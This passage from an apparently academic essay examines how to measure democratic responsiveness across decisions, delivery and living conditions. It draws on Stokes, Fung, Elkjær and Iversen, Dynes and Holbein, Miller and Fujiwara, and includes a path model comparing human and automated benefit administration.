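If voters want results, a politician might serve them better by breaking a promise than by keeping it. The political scientist Susan Stokes examined this possibility in Latin America in *Mandates and Democracy* (2001). She describes how governments there cut tariffs and state jobs and sold hundreds of state companies in the late twentieth century. Some of the presidents responsible had campaigned against such policies. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori ran in 1990 against a rival who promised a sudden programme of market reform, then imposed one himself within two weeks of taking office.

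*Mandates and Democracy* models a politician who runs for office, governs, and then runs for re-election, and who cares about both voters' incomes and staying in power. Voters are unsure which policies will help them and may change their minds when they see the results. A candidate who thinks an unpopular policy would be best for voters may therefore hide this view, adopt the policy after winning, and hope that voters will support it by the next election. A study of decisions would find this government unresponsive because it did the opposite of what voters asked for, but a study of conditions might find that voters got the results they wanted.

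People have long disagreed about whether politicians who switch policies after an election fail to represent voters. In the nineteenth century the Marquess of Hartington attacked his fellow Liberal William Gladstone for changing course on Irish home rule straight after an election. Stokes also recounts how an English mother took Tony Blair's government to court for phasing out her daughter's scholarship, which she said Labour had promised to protect. The judge ruled that election pledges were legally irrelevant. According to *The Other Side of Neoliberalism*, Stokes considers politicians who switch policies "good representatives" if they believe they are acting in voters' best interests.

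However, it is hard to tell what such politicians believe. Those who want to serve voters and those who want to enrich themselves both have reason to hide an unpopular plan. Stokes found evidence that politicians hid their plans because they feared losing, but she acknowledged that this could not show which kind of politician they were (quoted on the blog Equality by Lot, 2014). Re-election does not show this either. *The Other Side of Neoliberalism* points out that incumbents can avoid defeat by compensating the losers from reform just before an election. Fujimori was re-elected in 1995 after inflation had fallen from several thousand percent a year to below 20 percent, but he had also closed Congress in 1992.

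### From interests to results

The political scientist Archon Fung describes the route from voters to results in more detail than the four stages P, D, S and W. His account appears in a 2006 chapter on democratising the policy process, and Fung (2011), in *Démocratiser le processus d'élaboration des politiques*, repeats it in French. The chain has seven steps:

interests → preferences → signals → mandates → policies → execution → results

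Citizens have interests and form preferences for policies they think will serve those interests. They signal these preferences by voting, and the winners have a mandate to make policies, which agencies then carry out. If all goes well, the results serve the interests citizens started with.

Elections connect the steps in the chain in two ways. Voters can choose politicians who share their preferences, which Fung calls representation, and remove politicians who produce bad results, which he calls accountability. Accountability makes conditions relevant to democratic theory, because voters can punish a government for rising poverty without having an opinion about its policies.

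Fung identifies four weak points. People may not know which policies would serve their interests, or may change their minds as soon as they hear a new argument. Votes tell politicians little about what voters want on any particular issue. Elections may be too weak to control politicians, who may be unable to control agencies. Finally, the state may be unable to produce the result, because economic development depends partly on businesses, while education and public safety depend partly on what citizens do.

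A study that compares preferences with laws misses the first of these problems because it doesn't examine what comes before preferences, and it misses the last because it doesn't examine what happens after laws pass. However, interests are harder to study than preferences. A researcher can ask people what they want, but has to work out what would be good for them and may get it wrong.

### Who gains from taxes and benefits

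Elkjær and Iversen think this risk is worth taking for economic policy, because survey answers can also mislead. Their simulation in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (2020) shows how. In the simulated country, the poor want the government to spend 50 percent of national income, the middle class 30 percent and the rich 10 percent. The government listens only to the middle class, so spending averages 30 percent, but spending rises in recessions and falls in booms. The rich are better informed about economic policy and want spending to follow this cycle. Some of the poor and middle class think a government should cut back in hard times, as a household would.

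Elkjær and Iversen then compared changes in spending with changes in what each class wanted, as many studies of real countries do. Only the rich appeared to have influence, even though the simulated government ignored them. Their answers moved with spending because they understood the cycle. When Elkjær and Iversen used real surveys, they again found that changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich. The simulation shows how the usual method could go wrong, but it does not prove that the rich's better information explains the real results. The level of spending followed the preferences of the middle class, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for which parties had governed. Bartels took this as a sign that politicians' own preferences mattered more, whereas Elkjær and Iversen say it shows that the middle class is represented through parties.

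Two years later, in *The Democratic State and Redistribution*, Elkjær and Iversen (2022) used no survey answers. They argue that people can vote in line with their class interests without knowing much about policy, because they know which party is on their side. They assume that each class wants the highest possible income after taxes and benefits, so the rich want no redistribution. The middle class wants to tax the rich up to the point where a higher rate would raise less money, and the poor want to tax both other classes up to that point. They expect the middle class to have the most power because it can form a majority with either the rich or the poor.

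They measure how well each class does by its transfer rate:

transfer rate = (income after taxes and benefits − income before) ÷ income after

Suppose the government taxes a rich household at rate t and gives all the money to a middle-class household. If the rich household earns y_H and the middle-class household earns y_M, their transfer rates are

rich: −t ÷ (1 − t)

middle class: t·y_H ÷ (y_M + t·y_H)

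The formula for the rich does not include their income. So if the middle class keeps its power as the rich get richer, the transfer rate of the rich should stay the same and the middle class's rate should rise. The table shows an example in which the middle-class household always earns $50,000.

| Income of the rich household | Tax rate | Transfer | Transfer rate, rich | Transfer rate, middle class |
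|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 | −11.1% | 28.6% |
| $400,000 | 10% | $40,000 | −11.1% | 44.4% |
| $400,000 | 5% | $20,000 | −5.3% | 28.6% |

In the last row, the middle-class household receives as much as it did at first, but the rich household has kept all of its extra income. The rich household therefore gives up a smaller share of its income, which Elkjær and Iversen would treat as evidence that the rich had become more powerful.

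They applied this method to 17 advanced democracies between 1980 and 2019, although most of the data end in 2016 or 2017. Their data came from the World Inequality Database, which combines surveys, tax returns and national accounts to divide all of a country's income among its adults. For the three classes, they used the poorest 20 percent, the middle 20 percent and the richest 1 percent.

Before taxes and benefits, the richest 1 percent's share of income grew by an average of 36 percent, while the middle group's share shrank by about 7 percent and the poorest group's by 19 percent. Governments offset much of this change. Counting only cash, the transfer rate stayed roughly constant for the rich but rose from 5 to 7 percent for the middle group and from 18 to 27 percent for the poorest group. When Elkjær and Iversen also counted public services such as schools and health care, they found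 that the net contribution of the rich rose from 57 to 68 percent of their income after taxes and benefits. In Europe, the incomes of the poorest and middle groups grew almost as fast as the average.

The United States was the great exception. Its economy grew by 77 percent between 1980 and 2016, but the middle group's income grew by only 56 percent and the poorest group's by 33 percent. The last figure falls to 13 percent if one assumes that health care is the only public service that redistributes income. Elkjær and Iversen offer several conjectures about why the United States differed. American institutions give extra weight to conservative rural areas and make it easy to block new laws, business lobbies are unusually influential, and racial divisions weaken support for helping the poor.

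These figures fall between delivery and conditions. Taxes collected and benefits paid are part of S, whereas the income a family has left to live on is closer to W. Public services are closer to S, because the main analysis credits each person with an equal share of the services' value. A school therefore adds the same amount to a family's measured income whether its pupils all learn to read or learn nothing. Elkjær and Iversen also note that policing can harm some of the people it is meant to serve, and that they cannot identify this harm from their data.

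### Why studies of laws can reach a different verdict

Elkjær and Iversen give the middle class a much larger role than Gilens did when he studied proposed policy changes. Part of the difference may be that Gilens's data came from the United States, which is an outlier in Elkjær and Iversen's study. But the two methods could also produce different results for the same country.

Gilens gave each proposal equal weight, whereas Elkjær and Iversen counted money, so a large pension scheme could outweigh dozens of minor laws. A study of proposed changes also gives little weight to existing programmes. Social Security, the American public pension, supports millions of people every year whether or not anyone proposes to change it. Transfers can also grow without a new law. In the second row of the table, they double although the tax rate is the same. Elkjær and Iversen doubt that governments could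 rely on this in practice, because people have more reason to shield their income from tax as they get richer. All 17 countries reformed their tax and benefit systems several times.

Another difference is that Gilens compared policy with people's stated preferences, while Elkjær and Iversen compared it with interests they had inferred. In their analysis, a middle-class voter who opposes heavy taxes on the rich as unfair would count as a winner if the government raised those taxes. Their results are therefore evidence that incomes matched assumed interests, not that voters influenced policy.

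### Benefiting is not governing

People can benefit from what a government does without having any power over it. In the 17 countries, for example, the transfer rate of the poorest group rose more than that of the middle group. Elkjær and Iversen do not conclude that the poor had become more powerful, because left-wing parties and unions were by most accounts weaker than 30 years earlier. They think the poor gained partly because the middle class wanted public services and social insurance that poor people also use, and they admit that much of the increase remains unexplained. But if the poor could gain this much without power, the gains of the middle class alone do not prove that it had power. The argument that it did also depends on the theory that the middle class decides who governs.

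American social scientists had a similar dispute in the 1960s and 1970s about who ran their cities. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, recording whose proposals succeeded and who blocked them. Hardly anyone except the mayor had much influence in more than one of these areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Nelson Polsby, who had worked on the study, defended its method in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), arguing that researchers should judge who has power by who gets their way in actual decisions.

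The sociologist G. William Domhoff thought this was too narrow and proposed "who benefits" as another indicator of power. If nearly everyone wants wealth, health and safety, the people who have the most of them are probably powerful. Domhoff used this indicator alongside others, such as who holds important positions and who wins political conflicts. In *Who Really Rules?* (1978), he re-examined New Haven and argued that business leaders and Yale University had shaped its redevelopment far more than Dahl had recognised.

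Measuring conditions can reveal power that a study of decisions would miss. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off the agenda, so it had little need to lobby. A researcher looking for Gary's decisions on pollution in the early 1950s would have found few, but one who measured the air would at least have had reason to ask who gained from leaving it dirty.

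It would not have answered that question, though. In a later edition of his book, Polsby replied that any state of affairs benefits some people more than others, and that this does not show that those people created it, maintain it or could prevent it from changing.

Barry's idea of luck, or getting what you want without trying, makes the disagreement more precise. He divided a person's success, or how often she gets what she wants, into two parts:

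success = luck + decisiveness

Decisiveness is how much a group's efforts raise its chance of getting what it wants. Suppose a city's landlords get the housing policy they want 90 percent of the time, but would get it 85 percent of the time if they did nothing. Tenants get what they want 40 percent of the time, but would get it 20 percent of the time if they did nothing. The landlords are much more successful, but the tenants are four times as decisive, because their efforts add 20 percentage points while the landlords' add 5. A study of who benefits measures success, whereas Dahl's formula for power is much closer to decisiveness.

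In an extreme case, a benevolent ruler gives his subjects almost exactly the conditions they want, but they have no influence over him. He keeps child poverty at 3 percent and the air clean because he thinks it is right, and his subjects are delighted. If they came to care less about poverty and more about low taxes, he would ignore them, and child poverty would stay at 3 percent.

Benjamin Constant described such an arrangement two centuries ago, in a passage that Fung quotes at the start of his article. Constant imagined rulers who offer to provide the people's happiness as long as the people leave everything to them, and he said the people should refuse. Kolodny's argument for equal influence leads to the same conclusion.

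### Measuring how conditions would change

Defenders of W can reply that the benevolent ruler is a problem only for researchers who measure how good conditions are. On their view, researchers should instead measure how much conditions would change if people's preferences changed, as others do for laws. The ruler's subjects would then score zero, however well they lived. The citizens of a poor democracy could score highly even if many of their children were poor, as long as child poverty fell when voters made reducing it a higher priority.

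This reply does not settle a harder case, in which another ruler reads opinion polls every month and adjusts taxes and benefits to match. Conditions would then depend on what people wanted, so the people would have influence by Nagel's definition, even though the ruler could stop reading the polls at any time. To find out whether their influence was secure, a researcher would also have to ask what would happen if the ruler lost interest in public opinion.

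Measuring influence by how outcomes respond to changes in preferences requires data that few studies have. Elkjær and Iversen assume that each class always wants the highest possible income, so their data would not be enough, because the preferences in them never change.

Asking people directly is difficult too. Almost everyone wants less child poverty, so asking whether they do would get much the same answer everywhere. People differ more in what they would give up for it. A survey could ask how much extra tax they would pay to reduce child poverty from 10 to 8 percent, but researchers would need comparable answers from many places or years. They would also need to separate the effect of preferences from the many other causes of poverty, and to account for the possibility that a rise in poverty changes what people want.

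Buchanan's study of air pollution comes fairly close to this ideal. When searches about pollution rose by one standard deviation, nitrogen dioxide in the average area was about 1.1 percent lower the following year, controlling for earlier pollution and the local economy. Yet searches had no clear effect on local enforcement of the Clean Air Act. Buchanan infers that officials responded in ways that enforcement records don't capture, such as through zoning rules and building permits. If so, a researcher who measured only enforcement would have missed the public's influence on air quality.

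But Buchanan did not observe these other policies, so something else may have reduced pollution after public concern rose. Searches also measure how worried people are about dirty air, not how many jobs or how much money they would give up to clean it. And it took satellite readings for hundreds of areas over nine years to detect a change of about 1 percent.

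## How one society gets different scores at different stages

Two societies can have equally responsive laws while their agencies respond to the public very differently. A simple model of the chain from preferences to conditions shows how far the scores can diverge and how much data a researcher would need to detect the difference. The model uses invented numbers, and evidence on the real values comes later.

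### The chain in three equations

Suppose a country has many districts, and each sets its own child benefit. A researcher records four things in each district: support for a larger benefit (P), the monthly benefit set by local law (D), the average payment that eligible families receive (S), and the share of children above the poverty line (W).

The researcher then standardises each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the districts differ. A district with P = 1 is therefore one standard deviation above average in its support. The model is

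D = aP + noise

S = bD + eP + noise

W = cS + noise

The coefficient a measures how strongly the law follows opinion, b how strongly payments follow the law, and c how strongly poverty follows payments. The side route, e, is any effect of opinion on payments that bypasses the law, as when caseworkers in a sympathetic town approve borderline claims. The noise in each line is everything else that matters at that stage, and the model assumes it is unrelated to preferences and to the noise at other stages.

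The first line is Wlezien's standard model of responsiveness with different letters. Here a is the slope, and e is the side route rather than the noise. The line has no constant because standardising removes it.

The effect of P on D is a. To find its effect on S, substitute the first line into the second:

S = b(aP + noise) + eP + noise = (ab + e)P + noise

Substituting this into the third line gives

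W = c(ab + e)P + noise

These results come from multiplying the coefficients along each route and then adding up the routes, a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921 and that Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, recommends reviving. Since the variables are standardised, each total effect is also the correlation between P and the outcome, which a researcher can estimate from data. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in the outcome that preferences cause. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) accepts this measure for linear models like this one.

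### One legislature, three administrations

In all three cases, a is 0.8 and c is 0.3, so the legislature and the economy stay the same and only the administration changes. In the first case, human officials follow the law fairly loosely (b = 0.6) and also respond to local opinion directly (e = 0.2). In the second, software applies the law almost exactly (b = 0.95) and does not respond to local opinion directly (e = 0). In the third, software again does not respond to local opinion directly (e = 0), but what it delivers has little to do with the law (b = 0.2).

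| Administration | b | e | Decisions: a | Delivery: ab + e | Conditions: c(ab + e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.204 |
| Faithful automation | 0.95 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| Decoupled automation | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.048 |

To put these scores into dollars, suppose that in all three cases one standard deviation is 5 percentage points of support, $20 a month in both the law and the payments, and 2 percentage points of child poverty. If support rises by 5 percentage points, the law adds $16 a month in every case. Families receive $13.60 of this under human administration, $15.20 under faithful automation and $3.20 under decoupled automation. Child poverty falls by about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively.

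Faithful automation makes delivery more responsive than human administration does, even though it closes the side route. Following the law more closely adds 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.28 to responsiveness, and closing the side route subtracts 0.2. The software must have a b above 0.85 for the gain to exceed the loss. With a b of 0.8, it would follow the law much better than human officials do, but voters would have less influence over payments than under those officials.

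The side route also preserves some of voters' influence if the legislature stops responding to them altogether (a = 0). Delivery would then still have a score of 0.2 under the human officials, but zero under faithful automation.

### How much data it takes to tell the cases apart

A researcher who does not know these coefficients has to estimate the correlations from a sample of districts. The usual way to compare two correlations is to apply Fisher's transformation, which makes their sampling errors roughly normal:

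z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

If both samples have n independent observations, the difference between the two transformed correlations has a standard error of √(2 ÷ (n − 3)), according to the manual for Stata's *power twocorrelations*, a command in a statistics program. The sample size needed for each case is therefore

n = 3 + 2 × [(1.960 + 0.842) ÷ (z(r₁) − z(r₂))]²

The figure 1.960 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that if there is no difference, the test has a 1 in 20 chance of detecting one anyway. The figure 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 percent. For correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, the formula gives a sample size of 277 per group, which matches the manual's example.

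At the delivery stage, the correlation is 0.68 for human administration and 0.16 for decoupled automation. The transformation turns these into 0.829 and 0.161, and the formula gives 39 districts per case as the number needed to tell the two apart. At the conditions stage, the correlations are 0.204 and 0.048, which become 0.2069 and 0.0480, and the number needed rises to 625 districts per case. At the decisions stage, both correlations are 0.8, so no number of districts is enough to distinguish the two cases.

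| Comparison | Decisions | Delivery | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and decoupled | No number suffices | 39 | 625 |
| Faithful and decoupled | No number suffices | 26 | 467 |
| Human and faithful | No number suffices | 566 | About 24,800 |

Gilens studied 1,779 proposals, nearly three times the 625 observations needed when influence is measured by real conditions. But he measured decisions, so a study like his could not separate these cases no matter how many proposals it included.

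A researcher who measures conditions with too little data risks mistaking a failure to find a change for evidence that nothing changed. With 50 districts per case, the test would have a 90 percent chance of detecting decoupling at delivery but only about a 12 percent chance at conditions. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen describes a review of articles in a 1984 psychology journal that found seven studies making this kind of inference. The typical test in those studies would have had a 25 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

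The sample sizes assume independent observations. Opinion and spending change slowly, so 39 years of data from one country would usually give much less information than data from 39 separate districts. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated two unrelated, slowly varying quantities and measured each a million times. Their correlation differed from zero by about as much as it would have with only 1,900 independent measurements.

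More data also cannot correct for a common cause. Suppose rich districts tend to want larger benefits and have better-run offices, which pay more of what they owe. If this added 0.52 to the correlation between opinion and payments, decoupled automation would score 0.68 at delivery, the same as human administration. The researcher would need to account for wealth or find a change in opinion unrelated to wealth.

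### Why later stages usually reveal less about preferences

The scores in the example fall from each stage to the next. A theorem called the data-processing inequality explains part of this pattern. It concerns mutual information, or how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols,

I(P; S) = H(P) − H(P | S)

where H(P) is the uncertainty about preferences and H(P | S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one learns what was delivered. Both are usually measured in bits.

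Suppose there is no side route, so each stage depends on earlier ones only through the stage just before it. This is a strict chain, P → D → S → W, and the inequality states that

I(P; D) ≥ I(P; S) ≥ I(P; W)

An agency that learns about voters only from the statute can lose information about them but cannot add any, so payments cannot reveal more about what voters want than the law does. Poverty rates, in turn, cannot reveal more than payments do. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, study how much information is lost at each step when the links are noisy.

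The proof is short. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) splits the information that two later stages jointly carry about the first in two ways. With the law and payments as the later stages, this gives

I(P; D, S) = I(P; D) + I(P; S | D) = I(P; S) + I(P; D | S)

The term I(P; S | D) measures how much information payments add about preferences once the law is known. In a strict chain this term is zero, and because I(P; D | S) cannot be negative, I(P; D) must be at least as large as I(P; S).

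A side route breaks the proof, because I(P; S | D) is no longer zero. If two districts have the same law but caseworkers in one are more generous because local people want them to be, the payments contain information about opinion that the law does not. The inequality may then fail, although it doesn't have to. When the variables are normally distributed, the information depends only on the correlation r:

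I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

So delivery reveals more than decisions whenever ab + e is greater than a, or equivalently, when all the coefficients are positive and b is below 1, whenever

e > a(1 − b)

Under human administration in the example, delivery would score higher than decisions only if e exceeded 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Because e is only 0.2, decisions carry 0.74 bits about preferences and delivery carries 0.45. If e were 0.4, delivery would score 0.88 and payments would carry 1.07 bits, more than the law does.

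Without a side route, delivery can't carry more information than the law does, and it may carry none. Under decoupled automation, delivery carries only 0.02 bits, even though the law carries as much as before.

The inequality also does not limit the size of an effect. A law that adds $50 a month might raise the average payment by $60, if the publicity leads more eligible families to claim. The average payment would then rise by more than the law added, but it would provide no more information about voters. The inequality does not carry over to causation in general, either. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, define a version of mutual information based on what happens when someone deliberately sets a variable, and find that the corresponding inequality can fail.

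### Weak slopes and noisy outcomes

A low score can mean that voters have lost influence, or that they still have it but other things move the outcome much more. Standardised coefficients mix these two possibilities together. As Pearl sets out, the slope in ordinary units is

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of outcome ÷ standard deviation of cause)

Two agencies can both have a b of 0.2, no side route, and a legal benefit with a standard deviation of $20 across districts. The first agency's payments also have a standard deviation of $20, so its slope is 0.2 × 20 ÷ 20 = 0.2. When the legal benefit rises by a dollar, families get 20 cents more. This is the decoupled automation from the example, and voters really have lost most of their influence over payments.

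The second agency's payments have a standard deviation of $95, because backlogs and computer failures cause large errors in both directions. Its slope is 0.2 × 95 ÷ 20 = 0.95, so families get 95 cents of each extra dollar on average. If people's preferences changed, average payments would change almost as much as the law did. By Nagel's definition, the voters still have their influence, even though errors can leave a family $90 short.

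More data would help tell these agencies apart. With 100 districts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second agency's slope would run from about 4 cents to $1.86, which includes the first agency's 20 cents. With 2,500 districts, it would run from 77 cents to $1.13. More data on the first agency would only make it clearer that its slope was small.

Some noise comes from the measurement rather than the agency. If recording errors account for half the variation in recorded payments, a true correlation of 0.68 will look like 0.48. If those errors are random, the slope in dollars will still be right on average. Random errors in the opinion surveys are more harmful because they make both the correlation and the slope look smaller.

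Standardised scores can also differ between societies because opinion varies more in one than in the other. Suppose two legislatures would respond in the same way to a given change in support, but districts in the second country differ only half as much in what they want. If the first has an a of 0.8, the second will have an a of about 0.55. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* advises against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations for this kind of reason. A researcher comparing real administrations should therefore also report slopes in dollars or percentage points.

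Janzing and colleagues draw a related distinction between factual and potential influence. Mutual information measures factual influence, which is how much an outcome depends on a cause as the cause actually varies. Channel capacity measures potential influence, which is the most the outcome could depend on that cause. If nearly every district wants the same benefit, opinion will explain little of the variation in payments, even if the agency would respond readily to a change in opinion. Potential influence is arguably closer to what supporters of democracy care about, but it is harder to estimate because it includes responses to opinions that people rarely or never hold.

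### Feedback, thresholds and delay

In the model, causes run only from preferences to conditions. Real governments also react to conditions, and this feedback can make correlations very misleading. Kennaway simulated a controller, similar to a thermostat, that keeps a quantity at a target despite outside disturbances. When the target was fixed, the correlation between the controller's output and the quantity it controlled was 0.002, even though the output held the quantity steady.

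A government that increased the child benefit whenever poverty began to rise would produce a similar pattern. Poverty would barely change even as the benefit changed a great deal, so a researcher might conclude that the benefit had no effect on poverty.

A later stage can even score higher than an earlier one. In a second simulation, Kennaway also let the target vary. The controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.998 with the target, but the controller's output had a correlation of only 0.72 because it also had to offset the disturbances. If the target were the poverty rate that voters will accept, the actual poverty rate would follow their preferences more closely than the benefit would. The effect would be weaker in practice because governments adjust benefits far more slowly than this controller adjusted its output, but feedback is a reason not to assume that scores always fall from one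 stage to the next.

The model also assumes that equal changes have equal effects, but many political effects have thresholds. A rise in support from 45 to 49 percent may not change the law, while a rise from 49 to 51 percent wins a referendum. An extra $50 a month lifts a family out of poverty only if its income is less than $50 below the poverty line. A single slope averages these cases, so it may not describe any of them well.

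Effects can also cancel out. Janzing and colleagues describe an outcome that occurs only when two independent coin tosses differ. Changing one toss always reverses the outcome if the other stays the same, but the average effect is zero. An agency might do what the public wants under one party and the opposite under another. A researcher who ignored which party was in office could conclude that the public had no influence over delivery, even though it determined what the agency did every year.

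Finally, the model leaves out time lags. Gilens allowed four years for a proposal to become law, and delivery and changes in conditions may take years longer. Suppose payments follow opinion after three years, and the correlation between present and past opinion is multiplied by 0.7 for each year between them. A researcher who compared opinion and payments in the same year would then find a correlation of 0.68 × 0.7³, or about 0.23. Human administration would look almost as unresponsive as decoupled automation, which scores 0.16 when measured with the correct lag.

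## Do living conditions follow from who governs?

In the previous section's example, delivery (S) had a modest effect on conditions (W). If governments have almost no effect on conditions, W is a poor outcome variable, because it would stay the same whatever voters wanted. Wlezien raised this problem for economic growth. American states allow a broader test because they set their own taxes, criminal laws, school funding and minimum wages, and control of them often passes from one party to the other.

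### Party control in the American states

In *Noisy Retrospection*, Dynes and Holbein (2020) asked whether conditions in a state change when one party replaces the other. They collected 47 measures covering the economy, crime, education, health and family life, civic life and the environment, and focused on the 28 with the most years of data. Most of their results concern conditions two or four years after a change of party, since voters usually have to judge a government within that time.

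Dynes and Holbein made 112 simple comparisons between Democratic and Republican control of each legislative chamber, the governorship and all three together, and 69 showed a statistically significant difference. States that Democrats fully controlled had lower incomes, higher unemployment and more murders, but they may have had the same problems before the Democrats took over.

Dynes and Holbein used two methods to separate the effect of the governing party from other differences between states. The first, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. If unemployment falls by 1 percentage point in states that switch to the Democrats and by 0.8 points in states that do not switch, the estimated effect of the switch is a fall of 0.2 points. The two researchers also allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend.

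The second method, regression discontinuity, compares states where a party barely won control with states where it barely missed. When control is almost a matter of chance, the two groups of states should be similar in other ways. In the Niskanen Center's *Do Democrats and Republicans Get Different Results?* (2019), Holbein gives the example of Virginia, where control of one chamber came down to a single seat and a single vote.

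The differences between the parties almost disappeared. With the first method, only two of 84 estimates for single chambers and governorships were significant after four years, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance. The average effect was 0.8 percent of a standard deviation. When Dynes and Holbein compared full Democratic control with full Republican control, none of the estimates was significant. With the second method, five of 84 were significant, and only one remained so after they corrected for the number of tests. It was the effect of state senate control on health care spending, which is a budget measure, not a health outcome.

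These null results are fairly precise. For full party control, a typical 95 percent confidence interval ran from about −9 to +11 percent of a standard deviation. If unemployment has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this rules out an increase of more than about 0.2 points. An increase of that size would still mean about 11,000 jobs in a state with 5 million workers, so the results don't rule out effects that many people would care about.

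The results were similar up to eight years after a change of party and in states where one party had governed for a long time. Holbein cautions that long-term effects are hard to trace, because control may change again before they appear.

Dynes and Holbein conclude that voters who punish a party for the state of the economy may be responding to noise. They suggest that voters might do better to judge state officials by the policies they pass. This is also an argument for measuring influence by decisions (D).

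### Parties change policy, but only modestly

Party control does affect state policy. *Incremental Democracy* (D. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) used data on nearly 150 policies to score how liberal each state's policies were in every year from 1936 to 2014, then examined close elections and changes within states over time. Electing Democrats led to more liberal policies throughout the period, and the effect roughly doubled in recent decades as the parties moved apart.

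The effect was still small. Electing a Democratic governor instead of a Republican could be expected to raise monthly welfare payments by $1 to $2 per recipient and the share of policies on which the state had the liberal option by half a percentage point.

A small change in D would produce only a small change in W even if every link between them held, so the two studies don't show that the chain breaks there. Suppose the expanded child tax credit, at $250 or more a month per child, caused the whole 4.5-point fall in child poverty in 2021. In proportion, an extra $2 a month for every child would reduce child poverty by less than 0.04 points, which a study of 50 states would be very unlikely to detect.

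Using party control to study the public's influence also has a more basic problem. Voters in a state that the Democrats barely win want much the same things as voters in a state that they barely lose. Comparing the two states therefore shows what happens when the government changes and preferences do not, so it does not measure the public's influence.

Voters can have a great deal of influence over living conditions even when party control has no effect on those conditions. For example, both parties might work equally hard to keep unemployment at the level voters will accept. Unemployment would then not depend on which party governed.

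Dynes and Holbein consider a version of this explanation, in which both parties pursue the same popular results because they fear the voters. They doubt it, because the parties pass different laws even in closely divided states. But they also point out that different laws can produce similar results. Republicans might reduce the number of abortions by restricting clinics, and Democrats by making birth control easier to get.

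Other research also suggests that party control is a weak substitute for public opinion. Caughey and Warshaw studied eight decades of opinion and policy in the states, and found that states with more liberal publics gradually adopted more liberal policies. According to Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, only a fraction of this response came through changes in which party governed. The rest must have come about in other ways, such as politicians of both parties adjusting to what voters wanted.

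### Women's suffrage and child mortality

A change in who can vote is a better test, because it changes which preferences politicians have to take into account. Grant Miller studied women's suffrage in the United States, one of the largest such changes in the country's history. Women won the vote at different times in different places, starting with Wyoming Territory in 1869. Before the Nineteenth Amendment extended women's suffrage nationwide in 1920, 29 of the 48 states had given women at least some voting rights.

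In *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, a draft of an article published in 2008, Miller (2006) used these dates to test whether public spending and child deaths changed when women in a state gained the vote. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, reports that in the published version, health-related spending rose by 36 percent within a year and by 81 percent after five years. The estimate in the draft was only about 20 percent, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) also cite the 36 percent figure, along with a 24 percent rise in social spending.

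Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. Deaths fell only from diphtheria, meningitis and diarrhoeal disease, infectious diseases that killed many children at the time. This fits Miller's explanation. Scientists had recently discovered that germs cause disease, and governments began to pay for campaigns that taught parents to boil milk and water, wash their hands and breastfeed.

Politicians acted before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than $1 million a year for work on child health. A historian whom Miller quotes attributes the Act's passage mainly to "fear of being punished at the polls". Over the next seven years, programme workers visited more than 3 million homes.

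The states that chose to let women vote may already have cared more about children's health, but two of Miller's checks count against this explanation. Child mortality in these states did not start to rise or fall, relative to other states, just before women gained the vote. The effects were also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and states where the amendment imposed it.

Miller estimates that women's suffrage accounted for nearly 10 percent of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930, so most of the improvement had other causes. The effects of suffrage may have lasted beyond 1930. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues found that when the first antibiotics reached the United States in 1937, deaths among mothers fell further in states where women had gained the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment.

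### Electronic voting and birth weight in Brazil

Fujiwara studied people who already had the right to vote but whose votes often did not count. Brazil's paper ballots required voters to write down a candidate's name or number, but 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. As a result, officials discarded many blank and invalid ballots. In the mid-1990s the government developed a voting machine with a telephone-style keypad that displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a number that did not exist.

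There were not enough machines for the whole country in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. The machines reduced blank and invalid votes for state legislatures by more than 10 percent of turnout, and the reduction was larger where more people were illiterate.

State governments pay for much of Brazil's public health care, which poor people rely on more than rich people do. To see whether the extra votes changed what states did, Fujiwara compared states that switched to voting machines at different times. All voters had machines by the 2002 election, but a state with 80 percent of its voters in large municipalities made most of the switch in 1998, while a state with 20 percent made most of it in 2002. If the machines affected policy, the first state should have pulled ahead after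 1998, and the second should have caught up after 2002.

The table compares a state where every voter lived above the cutoff with one where none did. All figures are in percentage points, and the last column comes from a separate estimate that combines both periods.

| Outcome | Difference in change after the 1998 election | Difference in change after the 2002 election | Estimated effect of a full switch to machines |
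|---|---|---|---|
| Valid votes as a share of turnout | +9.2 | −11.1 | +10.2 |
| Health care as a share of state spending | +3.9 | −2.9 | +3.4 |
| Less educated mothers with at least seven prenatal visits | +12.2 | −2.3 | +6.9 |
| Babies of less educated mothers weighing under 2.5 kg | −0.37 | +0.53 | −0.53 |

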